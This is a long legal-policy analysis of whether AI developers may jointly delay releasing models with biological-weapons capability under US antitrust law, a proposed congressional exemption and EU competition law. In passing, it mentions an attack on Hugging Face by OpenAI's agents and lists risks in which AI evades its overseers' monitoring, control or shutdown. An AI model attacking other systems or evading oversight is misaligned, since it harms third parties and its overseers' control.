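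Even simple administration is fairly expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that enrolling auditors under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Technical investigations can be expensive too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. At that rate, twenty investigations a year would cost $8 million before staff pay, which a state as rich as California could afford.

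A state agency would find it harder to secure independence from developers. OpenAI gave METR the access for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A state agency would likewise depend on a developer for access to an unreleased model. It would also need people who understand both AI and biological weapons, whom frontier developers can pay far more than a state does. Some of the relevant research may be classified, so state officials might need federal help to see it.

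Supervision is still possible. The Court requires officials to make an informed decision, and they can rely on outside experts to run the experiments. But an agency that merely accepted each laboratory report would be little better than the insurance regulators who checked the arithmetic. California does not yet seem to have the staff to do more than that for a capability threshold, though the legislature could hire them if it wanted the scheme.

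A state with such an agency might not need the developers' agreement. It could order every developer to delay a dangerous model, including those that had refused to sign. The agreement would mainly help outside the state, because a state has limited power beyond its borders, while the four developers can promise to withhold a model everywhere.

### Limits outside the state

A delay that applied only in California would achieve little. People in Nevada could still use the model, and if its developer published the weights anywhere, people in California could download them. But a state that supports a nationwide delay risks a challenge under the Commerce Clause, the part of the US Constitution that gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long held that the clause also limits state laws when Congress has not acted, an implied limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

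The raisin programme survived such a challenge, although about 95 per cent of the crop left California. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the state regulated growers' sales to local packers, before the raisins entered interstate trade. It also regarded the glut as a local problem, and found that the programme matched what Congress was already doing for farmers. The developers could not easily use this reasoning, because they sell directly to customers across the country, and a biological attack would not be a local problem.

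They would get more help from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). There the Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. A state may therefore regulate its own market in ways that change how companies behave elsewhere. But the pork law applied only to sales in California. A challenger could argue that approving a delay for customers in Texas goes further, and it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

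Texas could also enforce its own antitrust law. The raisin case interpreted the Sherman Act and gave California no power to set aside another state's law. The Texas attorney general could therefore sue the four developers even if California had supervised every hold perfectly. The developers would need similar laws in many states, or a federal exemption that displaced state antitrust law.

Congress could also end the protection at any time. In the raisin case, the Court assumed that a federal marketing order would have replaced the state's programme, but federal officials had not issued one. The wine case gives an example of Congress withdrawing its permission. Federal law let states authorise producers to control resale prices from 1937 until Congress ended this in 1975. If Congress passed one of the current proposals to override state AI laws, the developers might lose their immunity in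 the middle of a delay, depending on the law's breadth.

Federal officials gave the raisin growers help that AI developers cannot count on. The Agriculture Department worked on the programme, and a federal corporation lent more than $5 million to support it. The Court took this as evidence that the programme fitted federal policy, and left open how it would have ruled otherwise. Yet the federal government's own lawyers told the Court that the programme violated the Sherman Act. In 2026 the leaders of both federal antitrust agencies are sceptical of an exemption for AI, so a state that approved a joint delay might face federal opposition from the start.

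Foreign courts would have no reason to follow the doctrine, because it rests on the division of power between Congress and the states. A customer in Germany could still bring a claim under EU competition law, which has its own, narrower protection for companies whose government forced them to act.

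## What would the exemptions proposed in Congress cover?

A bill before Congress would exempt the four developers' agreement from federal and most state antitrust law. The developers would have to notify the Justice Department before delaying a model but would not need its permission. If a customer sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The bill's sponsors had tried to attach an earlier version to the annual defense bill, which Congress was still negotiating in mid-November 2026.

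Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. Their announcements emphasise foreign spying. Banks's press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), focuses on combating Chinese espionage. Schiff's, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), stresses distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The bill would let American companies warn each other about such attacks. It also contains an exemption for agreements to delay AI, which would be a much bigger change to antitrust law.

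### Six kinds of risk

Both exemptions apply only to certain security risks. The bill covers the potential for any of these events:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a body that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
2. AI substantially helps somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
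3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a probable and significant effect on security or on public health or safety.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, its users or the authorities to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or substantially helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any event above.
6. Somebody gains unauthorised access to AI, for example by copying a model's weights, and this either creates a substantial risk of any event above or benefits one of the four governments.

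The four developers' agreement concerns biological weapons, so it easily falls within the risks the bill covers. The developers would not have to show that a particular model would lead to an attack, because the bill refers to AI's "potential". But the help a model could give must be substantial. If the developers set their test so strictly that it caught models no more useful than a biology textbook, a customer could argue that the agreement went beyond the covered risk.

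The item on self-improvement could cover some of the limits that Amodei wants on using AI to improve AI, but developers would have to connect those limits to a weapon, an attack on infrastructure, a loss of control or a hostile government. The list leaves out many other harms that people attribute to AI, such as unemployment, election manipulation and damage to children's mental health, so an agreement to delay a model for one of those reasons would get no protection.

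### Sharing information

The information-sharing exemption lets companies exchange information or assistance related to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a developer could lend a rival engineers to repair a broken safeguard. The companies do not have to notify anyone, but they must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, for example by testing for it or preventing it.

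A company that receives information may use it only for such a purpose and must have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. Suppose one developer tells the other three that its unreleased model has failed the biological-weapons test. Their safety staff may use the news to check their own models, but their sales staff should not learn that a competing product will be late.

The exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of information about prices or costs. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that share information about cyber threats, has a similar list, but it also rules out exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition. The bill omits both. Omitting competitive plans makes sense because a warning about an unreleased model almost inevitably reveals something about what its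 developer intends to sell, but the omission makes the internal controls more important.

### Agreeing to delay a model

The delay exemption would cover companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce a covered risk by delaying or limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. The four developers need it to cover only release. Because it includes the other activities, it would also cover the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

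The companies must send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Antitrust Division before they begin the delay. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. There is no fee, form or waiting period. The companies could file notice and put a model on hold the same day, whereas a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act might take months to arrange.

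Developers would not need anyone's approval. No official would have to examine the test, ask whether a less restrictive agreement would work, or attend the developers' meetings. The bill does not limit how long a delay may last, and the exemption has no expiry date. This departs widely from the pattern the Supreme Court described in 1940, in which officials examine and approve a plan before it becomes exempt from antitrust law. Congress is free to depart from that pattern, but a judge who knew that no official had reviewed the agreement might examine the developers' reasons more strictly.

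The lack of approval also leaves the developers unsure whether their agreement qualifies, even if the Antitrust Division reads the notice and does nothing. They might find out only years later, when a court rules on a customer's claim for treble damages.

### Why the bar on price-fixing and boycotts matters

The bill's bar on price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct applies only to the information-sharing exemption, not to agreements to delay. A summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), says companies would remain liable for price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization, but does not mention this limit.

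The drafters may have had a practical reason for the difference. A plaintiff can call it a boycott when competitors jointly refuse to supply a product. If the bar on boycotts applied to the delay exemption, it might cancel the protection Congress meant to give.

But the gap could allow much more than a delay. The four developers could agree with the main cloud companies that nobody will rent computers to a fifth developer until it adopts their safeguards. This would limit the development and training of AI, and the bill does not require that the AI be their own. Such an agreement would normally be a boycott, but the companies could claim the exemption if they proved that they wanted only to reduce the risk. The fifth developer could then no longer ignore the other four, as it could under a voluntary agreement, but private companies would be deciding whether a competitor may operate.

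Developers could also try to claim an exemption for price-fixing, though it would be harder to apply. For example, they might agree to charge at least $2,000 a month for any model with advanced biological knowledge, so that fewer people would use it. A high price does limit use, but a judge would probably reject this defence, because the developers could check customers' identities instead, and choosing the more profitable method suggests a commercial purpose. Judges also read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and might not accept that Congress had legalised price-fixing by leaving it off a list.

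Congress could fix the problem without weakening the protection for the four developers. It could apply the bar to both exemptions, state that a joint delay is not itself a boycott, and allow companies to limit only their own models.

### What the developers would have to prove

Both exemptions are affirmative defences. The developers would have to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not, that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. The bill does allow other purposes to account for an insubstantial part of the companies' action.

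A customer's lawyers would search the developers' internal messages for commercial motives. They might find a message from a sales director who welcomes a hold because it gives the company's existing model three more months without a strong competitor. The developers could answer that a company can profit from a hold without having agreed to it for that reason, and that the sales director had no part in the decision. This answer would be much weaker if the message came from the chief executive who negotiated the agreement.

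As Sacks pointed out, a developer may hold back a dangerous model because it fears product-liability claims. The bill does not settle whether avoiding a lawsuit over an attack is part of reducing the risk of an attack or a separate commercial purpose. The developers would do better to show that each term of their agreement helps to prevent an attack, because the definition focuses on the action rather than the person.

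Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is more favorable to companies on this point, because it requires the customer to prove an unlawful purpose. The bill would restore, for AI, the good-faith requirement that Congress dropped from that section in 1991. In return, the developers would not have to prove that the President had initiated their agreement or that an official had actively supervised it.

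The exemption would probably also block claims under state antitrust law, though the drafting is awkward. The bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 cyber act, which includes state laws only to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones. The bill adds that laws are consistent if they do not conflict. That should cover ordinary state antitrust statutes, but a plaintiff suing under an unusually strict one could argue that it conflicts with federal law and so falls outside the exemption. Stating that the exemption overrides state antitrust law would be safer.

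The bill does not mention consumer-protection claims. It also lacks a defence like the one in Section 708 for a company that breaks a customer contract because of the agreement.

### Secret notices and injunctions

The Justice Department would have to keep each notice secret, and people could not obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. This would protect dangerous details, such as which questions make a model explain how to grow a pathogen. The department could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to argue for one, so the Antitrust Division could not use it to build a criminal case.

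Read literally, the restriction might even prevent the department from using the notice to warn officials who work on biological defense, so the developers should send any such warning to those officials directly. Secrecy also hurts customers, who might not know that a product is late because of an agreement between competitors. If they found out and sued, they could request the notice from the developers, who would need to produce it anyway to show that they had filed it.

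The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the agreement if the developers fail to prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, whatever the developers intended.

Higher prices or slower innovation would not satisfy the test of overall risk. But an administration that opposed a pause could meet it by citing the risk from hostile governments, arguing that if the leading American developers stopped training for a year, China would be more likely to deploy a threatening model of its own. This argument would be fairly strong against a long pause in training, but weaker against the four developers' agreement, because they may continue to train and study a withheld model. The Attorney General might instead argue that defenders need the model to design vaccines, which is a good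 reason for the developers to give approved researchers access to it.

If the court stopped the agreement because it increased overall risk, the developers would not automatically owe damages. In that case, the bill removes only their protection from an injunction.

### A notice from the four developers

If the bill became law, the developers could send a notice like this:

> Developers A, B, C and D notify the Assistant Attorney General, Antitrust Division, that they will begin a joint restriction on 1 March 2027. A new AI model may substantially help somebody develop a biological weapon. Annex 1 contains test results for the companies' current models and explains why future models may be more dangerous. Each company will run the test in Annex 2 on every new model. If a model scores above 60 out of 100, its developer will not sell access to it or publish its weights until its safeguards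 pass the tests in Annex 3. The companies are acting together because somebody who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model, so a delay by one company would do little to reduce the risk. They may continue to train and study a withheld model, and may give approved researchers access for work on vaccines and detection. Each company sets its own prices and decides when to release a model that has passed. A company will tell the others only when a hold begins and ends. Named safety and legal staff will receive this information and will not share it with staff who work on prices, sales or product launches. A company that releases a withheld model will pay $500 million to a public-health charity that none of the companies controls. The agreement lasts two years, and the companies will send a further notice before each hold and before any change to these terms.

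The notice meets the formal conditions because it identifies a covered risk, and a delay in release is one of the restrictions the bill names. A further notice before each hold is safer because the bill is ambiguous. The developers cannot know when they sign which model will fail, and a customer might argue that a notice about possible future models did not describe a "specific" risk. Each further notice would have to go out immediately after a failed test, before the developer confirmed the hold to its rivals.

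Annex 2 should justify the score of 60 by explaining why a model above it gives substantial help and a model below it does not, ideally with evidence from independent experts. The developers' internal controls (the named staff and the ban on passing news to sales teams) would work only if the companies enforced them, since a plaintiff could ask for records of who had received each message.

It would be much harder to prove the exclusive purpose. The section on acting together does not mention lost customers, because a plaintiff would quote any reference to them as proof of a commercial purpose. But they are part of the real explanation, since each developer fears that it will lose business if it holds back alone. The developers would probably still have to discuss this fear in court. They would answer that they are giving up sales to prevent an attack, and that the agreement only stops a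 rival from exploiting that sacrifice. Sending the penalty to a charity helps their case, because no developer profits when another breaks the agreement.

The developers would probably satisfy the bill if their internal documents matched the notice. They would have a harder time satisfying it if the score of 60 happened to cover every new model that threatened their existing products.

### How the proposal changed between June and July

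In June, Latta had offered an earlier version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It exempted companies that exchanged information for the purpose of "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, but it did not mention agreements. A plaintiff could therefore have argued that the exemption protected developers' discussions but not their promises to delay. The developers could have replied that it made little sense to let them plan a delay and then punish them for carrying it out. The July bill resolves this by explicitly covering agreements.

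| | Cyber act of 2015 | Latta amendment, June 2026 | Schiff and Banks bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protected conduct** | Sharing information and assistance about cyber threats | Sharing information and assistance about AI risks, including to coordinate a delay | Sharing the same information and assistance, and agreeing to delay or limit AI |
| **Notice of a delay** | Does not cover delays | To the Attorney General and the FTC | To the head of the Antitrust Division |
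| **How officials can object** | Does not cover delays | A finding by either agency ends the exemption | The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction |
| **Expiry date** | Yes | None | None |

Latta's amendment and the July bill differ even more in who can end the exemption. Under the amendment, the companies would have lost it if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they lacked good faith or were being unreasonably anticompetitive. The agency would not have had to convince a judge first, and customers could then have sued for treble damages. The four developers could hardly have relied on such protection, because the FTC chairman has compared AI exemptions to "moat-digging". The July bill leaves the decision to a court and gives the FTC no role in it.

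The July bill covers a narrower set of risks than Latta's version, which also counted harm to national economic security from attacks on infrastructure. For self-improving AI, the July bill requires a "substantial" risk of harm, while Latta's required only a "reasonable" one.

### Does the 2015 cyber exemption already help?

The 2015 act would protect some of the warnings that AI developers want to exchange. If hackers tried to steal a model's weights, a developer could describe the attack to its rivals. But the act concerns threats to computer systems and the information on them. A model's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen threatens people, so a report about it may fall outside the act. An agreement to withhold the model certainly falls outside it.

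Companies also can't count on the act staying in force, because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. It first expired in September 2025, and in February 2026 Congress extended it only until the end of September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A draft House bill on AI would extend it through fiscal 2035, but Roll Call reports that political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal.

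Supporters of the new bill still see the 2015 act as a useful precedent. Schnabel and Crane (2026) build on it in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, arguing that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Their argument is convincing for warnings. These are probably legal already, but a cautious lawyer may want a statute before letting engineers talk to a competitor, and the public loses little if they do.

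The 2015 act is a less convincing precedent for joint delays. It did not permit companies to keep products off the market, so it doesn't show how such an exemption would work. Existing law also probably prohibits the four developers' agreement, so Congress would be changing the law rather than clarifying it, and would have to decide whether joint delays are worth the loss of competition.

### Amending the research statute instead

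Felstead has proposed amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research but excludes promises not to sell a product. If Congress removed that exclusion for AI safety, the per se rule would not apply to the four developers' promise, and they could avoid treble damages by notifying the agencies.

This would protect the four developers less than the Schiff and Banks bill would. They could still lose under the rule of reason, because courts do not accept safety as a reason for limiting competition, so Congress would also have to tell judges to count a reduction in catastrophic risk as a benefit.

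But an amended research statute would have some advantages. The government publishes a summary of each notice under the existing statute, so customers could learn that an agreement existed. Courts could weigh the agreement's effects instead of looking for a single motive, so developers that delayed a model for mixed reasons, as companies usually do, could still win. A modest amendment might be enough for a joint testing laboratory, which already qualifies for much of the statute's protection. Most developers would probably prefer a full exemption if they were making a binding promise not to release a model.

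### Where the proposal stands

Supporters tried to attach the exemption to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for decades, so members often add unrelated proposals to it.

The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's summary of the technology provisions does not include an antitrust exemption. The next day Latta introduced a separate bill, the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with eight cosponsors from both parties. This suggests that his June amendment was not in the defense bill, though he could have introduced the separate bill as a backup. The House sent the separate bill to the Judiciary Committee as H.R. 9914. The U.S. Senate version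 is S. 5105.

In the Senate, Schiff and Banks filed an amendment to the defense bill on 13 July. It followed Latta's June wording on delays, but required notice only to the Attorney General. That day's Congressional Record lists it among the amendments "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators had not rejected it and could take it up later. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on the defense bill, but 60 votes were needed, so it could not vote on the amendment at that stage.

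Press coverage in September made the outcome look less clear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt in its headline, but its opening sentence reports that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year. Both could be true if negotiators had agreed to include the exemption in a package that the full Senate never approved. Either way, an agreement among senators would not have made the exemption law.

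The Senate does not appear to have passed its own defense bill by 15 October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a text that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. On 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a compromise, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The main obstacles were the size of the defense budget and military action against Iran, neither of which concerns AI. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expects Congress to settle the defense bill and the defense spending bill "at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

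Negotiators could still add the exemption to the compromise. If they leave it out and Congress does not pass the separate bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. The proposal could still pass then, since its four main sponsors are split evenly between the parties and its supporters include Google and Encode AI, a group that campaigns on AI safety.

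In the meantime, the four developers would gain nothing by sending a notice. The bill would not require the Justice Department to keep the notice secret, and the developers would have given the department a written description of an agreement that antitrust law probably prohibits.

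## Could EU law exempt the agreement for its benefits?

Unlike US antitrust law, EU competition law already has a general exemption. Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union permits competitors to restrict competition if their agreement does enough good, and safety can count as a benefit. But the four developers would have to prove that their own customers gain more from the agreement than they lose. This would be difficult, because most of the people the agreement protects will never buy anything from them.

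### Why the agreement probably breaks Article 101(1)

Article 101(1) prohibits limits on production and technical development if they restrict competition by "object or effect". The Commission's complaint in the EU car-emissions cartel concerned technical development.

An agreement restricts competition by object if its terms and economic context show that it is harmful by nature. Nobody then has to prove that it had any actual effect. This resembles the US per se rule, except that the companies can still claim an exemption under Article 101(3).

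The closest case is about Irish beef processors. In the late 1990s Ireland had more slaughterhouses than it needed. A study that the government and the industry jointly commissioned recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six. In 2002 the ten main processors, which had about 93 per cent of the market, formed a society to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter, or 420,000 cattle a year. Companies that stayed would compensate those that left, through a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each one above it. Companies that left would shut their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not compete for two years. Ireland's Competition Authority sued.

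The processors argued that they wanted to rescue their industry, not to harm customers. They pointed out that they had not fixed prices and that those that stayed in the industry could produce as much as they liked. The European Court of Justice (ECJ) rejected these arguments in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008). It held that each company must decide its policy independently, and that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also has a legitimate aim. Good motives and time limits could matter only under Article 101(3). *Beef Industry Development Society investigation* (2011), a case summary from the Irish competition regulator (CCPC), reports that the processors never got a ruling on that because they withdrew their claim for an exemption in 2011 and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs.

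The four developers could point out that the Irish plan removed competitors to make the rest more profitable, whereas their agreement keeps all four in the market and reduces their sales. A court might therefore decide that the agreement is not harmful enough to be a restriction by object. But the developers would also be replacing separate decisions with a common policy, and their motives would not count at this stage. After the beef ruling, the European Commission (2008) described limits on capacity or production between competitors as hardcore restrictions. The developers would probably lose this point, and even if they won it, a customer could still prove a restrictive effect by showing that the agreement had delayed a better model.

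An agreement that breaks Article 101 without qualifying for an exemption is also void. A European court would therefore not enforce the agreed penalty against a developer that released a model it had promised to withhold.

### Four conditions, and who has to prove them

To qualify under Article 101(3), an agreement must meet all of these conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
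2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Until 2004 companies had to notify an agreement to the Commission, which alone could exempt it. Regulation 1/2003 abolished this system. Companies now assess their own agreements, and an agreement that meets the four conditions is lawful without approval. If the Commission, a national authority or a customer challenges it, the companies must prove that it meets all four. An EU country may not use its own competition law to prohibit an agreement that meets the conditions, so the developers would avoid the problem they have in the United States, where Texas can sue over an agreement that California has authorised. But they might wait years to learn whether a court agreed with their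 assessment.

The Commission can reduce this uncertainty by formally declaring, under Article 10 of the Regulation, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires this. National courts may not contradict such a decision, so it would protect the developers from lawsuits by customers as well as enforcement by officials. However, the Commission can make such a decision only on its own initiative, and it appears never to have done so.

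The Commission can also send an informal guidance letter to companies that raise a new or unresolved question, as the four developers certainly would. Like a US business review letter, a guidance letter does not bind the courts. In April 2020 the Commission sent a similar letter to medicine makers that wanted to coordinate the supply of scarce hospital drugs during the pandemic. It can therefore act quickly in an emergency, although those companies wanted to supply more of their products, while the developers would be holding some of theirs back.

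### How washing-machine makers won an exemption

The developers' best precedent comes from the old system. In September 1997 Europe's main washing machine makers agreed to stop making or importing their least efficient models. EU labels graded machines from A, the most efficient, to G. The makers would drop grades E, F and G after 1997 and grade D after 1999, with exceptions for a few types, such as very small machines. They would also help to bring average consumption down to 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of laundry by the end of 2000. An independent notary would collect each company's sales figures and give its competitors only the totals. The signatories had about 90 per cent of the market, rising to 95 per cent as others joined.

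Their trade association, CECED, asked the Commission for an exemption and got one on 24 January 2000, according to the European Commission's *EC Competition Policy Newsletter* (2000). The Spanish version of the published decision, the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), gives the wrong year.

The Commission first found that the agreement restricted competition by object. Makers could no longer compete across the whole range of efficiency, and each knew that its rivals would stop selling the cheaper grades. Of the 2,730 models available in 1995, 1,718 would disappear, though the grades concerned made up only 10 to 11 per cent of machines sold in 1997. Bringing a machine up to grade C would add €6.30 to €60 to its production cost.

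The Commission then went through the four conditions. New machines would use at least 15 to 20 per cent less energy. The agreement would achieve a 20 per cent improvement in four years, rather than the eight it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Buyers would pay more at first but recover the money through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months.

The public would gain too, because power stations would pollute less. CECED estimated that by 2010 the agreement would prevent 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 17,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 6,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide. The Commission valued a tonne of carbon dioxide at €41 to €61, sulphur dioxide at €4,000 to €7,000 and nitrous oxide at €3,000 to €5,000, which makes the reductions worth about €230 million to €360 million. On what it called reasonable assumptions, the Commission found that society would gain more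 than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It added that these gains would give users a fair share of the benefits even if buyers saved nothing.

The Commission also considered less restrictive methods. An overall target for the industry might fail because powerful retailers could keep ordering the inefficient grades. Information campaigns would not be enough because shoppers ignore the harm pollution does to other people. An existing eco-label rewarded the best machines without removing the worst from sale. Under the agreement, the makers would still compete on price, brand and performance, and companies outside it could sell whatever they liked. The exemption lasted until the agreement expired at the end of 2001. According to European Sources Online, the Commission later closed its cases on similar agreements for dishwashers and water heaters because the benefits outweighed the restrictions.

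The four developers would rely heavily on the Commission's remark about buyers who save nothing. They would argue that if cleaner air for everyone can justify removing a product, so can a lower risk of a biological attack. But the Commission did not need that remark, because buyers of washing machines did save money. The makers also had better machines ready to replace the ones they withdrew, whereas the developers' customers would have to wait.

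### Do benefits to non-customers still count?

The European Commission has since become stricter. Under its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it assesses agreements between competitors, a benefit counts only if it reaches consumers of the products concerned. In sustainability agreements, such as promises to pollute less, companies may rely on "collective benefits", which reach a wider section of society than their customers. But the companies must provide evidence of the benefits, identify who receives them, and show that their customers substantially overlap with this group or belong to it. They must also show that the customers' share, together with any other gains they receive, outweighs the customers' loss.

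For example, drivers who have to buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so that benefit counts. European shoppers who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton probably don't live near the cotton fields, so the cleaner water there doesn't count unless they are willing to pay more for it.

Critics wanted the Commission to accept benefits to people outside the market. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) reports that the Commission still refused in the final version, despite a fierce debate. Colangelo (2024) also concludes that the Commission cautiously kept to its traditional position. Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* calls the treatment of collective benefits a "narrow window" and contrasts it with the UK regulator's approach.

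The Guidelines include a hypothetical example that closely follows the washing-machine case, but the Commission's reasoning is now different. The Commission emphasises that the average buyer recovers the higher price within one to two years, and that washing-machine buyers make up the overwhelming majority of the population. It does not repeat the claim that benefits to society would be enough on their own.

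Article 101(3) is not limited to environmental agreements, and the Commission's examples in this chapter include the fat in processed food and the wages of textile workers. The Commission did not have weapons in mind when it wrote the chapter, but the developers could ask it to treat the risk of an attack like pollution, because attacks and pollution both harm people who took no part in the sale.

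The developers could probably show that their customers belong to the group that benefits, since an attack with a pathogen could kill customers too. Comparing the customers' gains with their losses is much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people in the EU by 0.1 percentage points. It would then save an average of 1,000 lives a year. If a court values each life at €3 million, the benefit is €3 billion a year, or about €6.70 for each of the EU's 450 million residents. Suppose also that the developers have 50 million customers in the EU, each of whom loses €12 a year by waiting for better models.

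The customers then lose a total of €600 million. Society gains five times as much, so the agreement would pass on the reasoning of 2000. It fails under the Guidelines because the customers' own share of the gain is only about €333 million. If the agreement lowered the risk by one in 500 instead, their share would double and the agreement would pass, so the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure with any confidence.

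When there is no data to calculate the benefits, the Commission accepts other evidence if it shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to customers. It gives particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations, so the developers would need more than their own test results.

They could also count what their customers would give up to protect other people. If a survey showed that the average customer would give up €6 a year, the total benefit would be about €12.70 per customer, slightly more than the €12 loss. The survey would have to separate customers' concern for others from concern for their own safety, or the same benefit would be counted twice. The Commission also warns companies not to project their own preferences onto customers.

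The Guidelines do not bind the ECJ, which could return to the broader reasoning of the washing-machine decision. But companies that assess their own agreement would take a serious risk by relying on that possibility.

### Would the developers meet all four conditions?

A delay alone does not improve a product. To show an efficiency gain, the developers would do better to emphasise the safeguards they build and test during the delay, which make the model safer to sell. The Commission requires gains to be objective, concrete and verifiable, so the developers would have to explain how the agreement reduces the risk of an attack and estimate by how much, as CECED did with tonnes of carbon dioxide.

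The gain also depends on who has signed. In the Commission's example, two of ten washing-machine makers agree to drop polluting models, which would probably achieve little because buyers would switch to the other eight. For the AI developers, a single outsider with an equally dangerous model would undo most of the benefit. The four therefore have to show that all other developers are some way behind, and their agreement is useful only while that remains true.

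EU law is more favorable to the developers than US law on whether the agreement is indispensable. The Commission generally expects each company to decide for itself and let customers reward good decisions, but it accepts that competitors may need an agreement if the first company to act would lose out, or if customers ignore the harm their purchases do to others. The US Supreme Court refused to consider a similar argument in the engineers' case. The Commission also accepts restrictions that align the companies' incentives, which could justify a penalty for breach. It treats monitoring and enforcement as a sign that a sustainability standard has a genuine purpose, whereas an American plaintiff would use them to prove an agreement.

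The developers would still have to rule out less restrictive methods, such as publishing their test results and deciding separately, or selling only filtered access. This would be easier for a delay of a year than for one of a few weeks, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each managed a delay of a few weeks on their own. If the EU's AI Act already requires each developer to deal with a risk, an agreement is not indispensable for meeting that duty, though it might be for reaching a substantially higher standard.

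The Commission interprets the condition on eliminating competition generously, so even an agreement among four leading developers could meet it. An agreement can cover an entire industry if the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important feature. The four would compete on price, speed, reliability and the quality of every model that passes the test. A coordinated pause in training would be harder to defend, because it would stop them from competing to build more capable models. The Commission tolerates a temporary loss of competition only if competition recovers fully afterwards, and a long pause might either let outsiders catch up or strengthen the leaders' positions.

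The hardest condition to meet, especially for the leading developers, is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The agreement protects the public only if nobody else sells an equally capable model, which is also when customers lose the most, because they cannot buy one elsewhere. If another developer does sell one, customers lose little, but an attacker can buy it too.

The developers can improve their chances of an exemption by letting verified customers use a filtered version of a withheld model as soon as tests show that this is safe. If this cut the average customer's loss from €12 to €5 a year, the agreement in the example would pass, because each customer gains about €6.70. Filtered access would also help the agreement meet the indispensability condition, since the developers would no longer be withholding more than they need to.

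### The public-interest exception

The ECJ has developed another exception, under which companies do not have to show that their customers benefit. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The ECJ agreed that the rule restricted competition but held that it did not violate Article 101(1), because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged the anti-doping rules under which they had been banned, and the ECJ used the same reasoning to uphold the rules.

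It restated the test in July 2026 in *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV*, a dispute over the German football federation's rules for players' agents. The restriction must pursue a legitimate objective in the public interest, be genuinely necessary to achieve it, and limit competition no more than that objective requires. Preventing a biological attack is a legitimate objective, so this exception would suit the developers much better than Article 101(3).

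But in December 2023 the ECJ held in *European Superleague Company* that the *Wouters* exception does not cover restrictions by object, meaning conduct that is harmful to competition by nature. Companies can defend such conduct only under Article 101(3). The case was about rules set by FIFA and UEFA, the governing bodies of world and European football. The rules required their approval for new competitions and let them punish clubs and players that joined an unapproved one. The company behind a proposed Super League of leading clubs challenged these rules.

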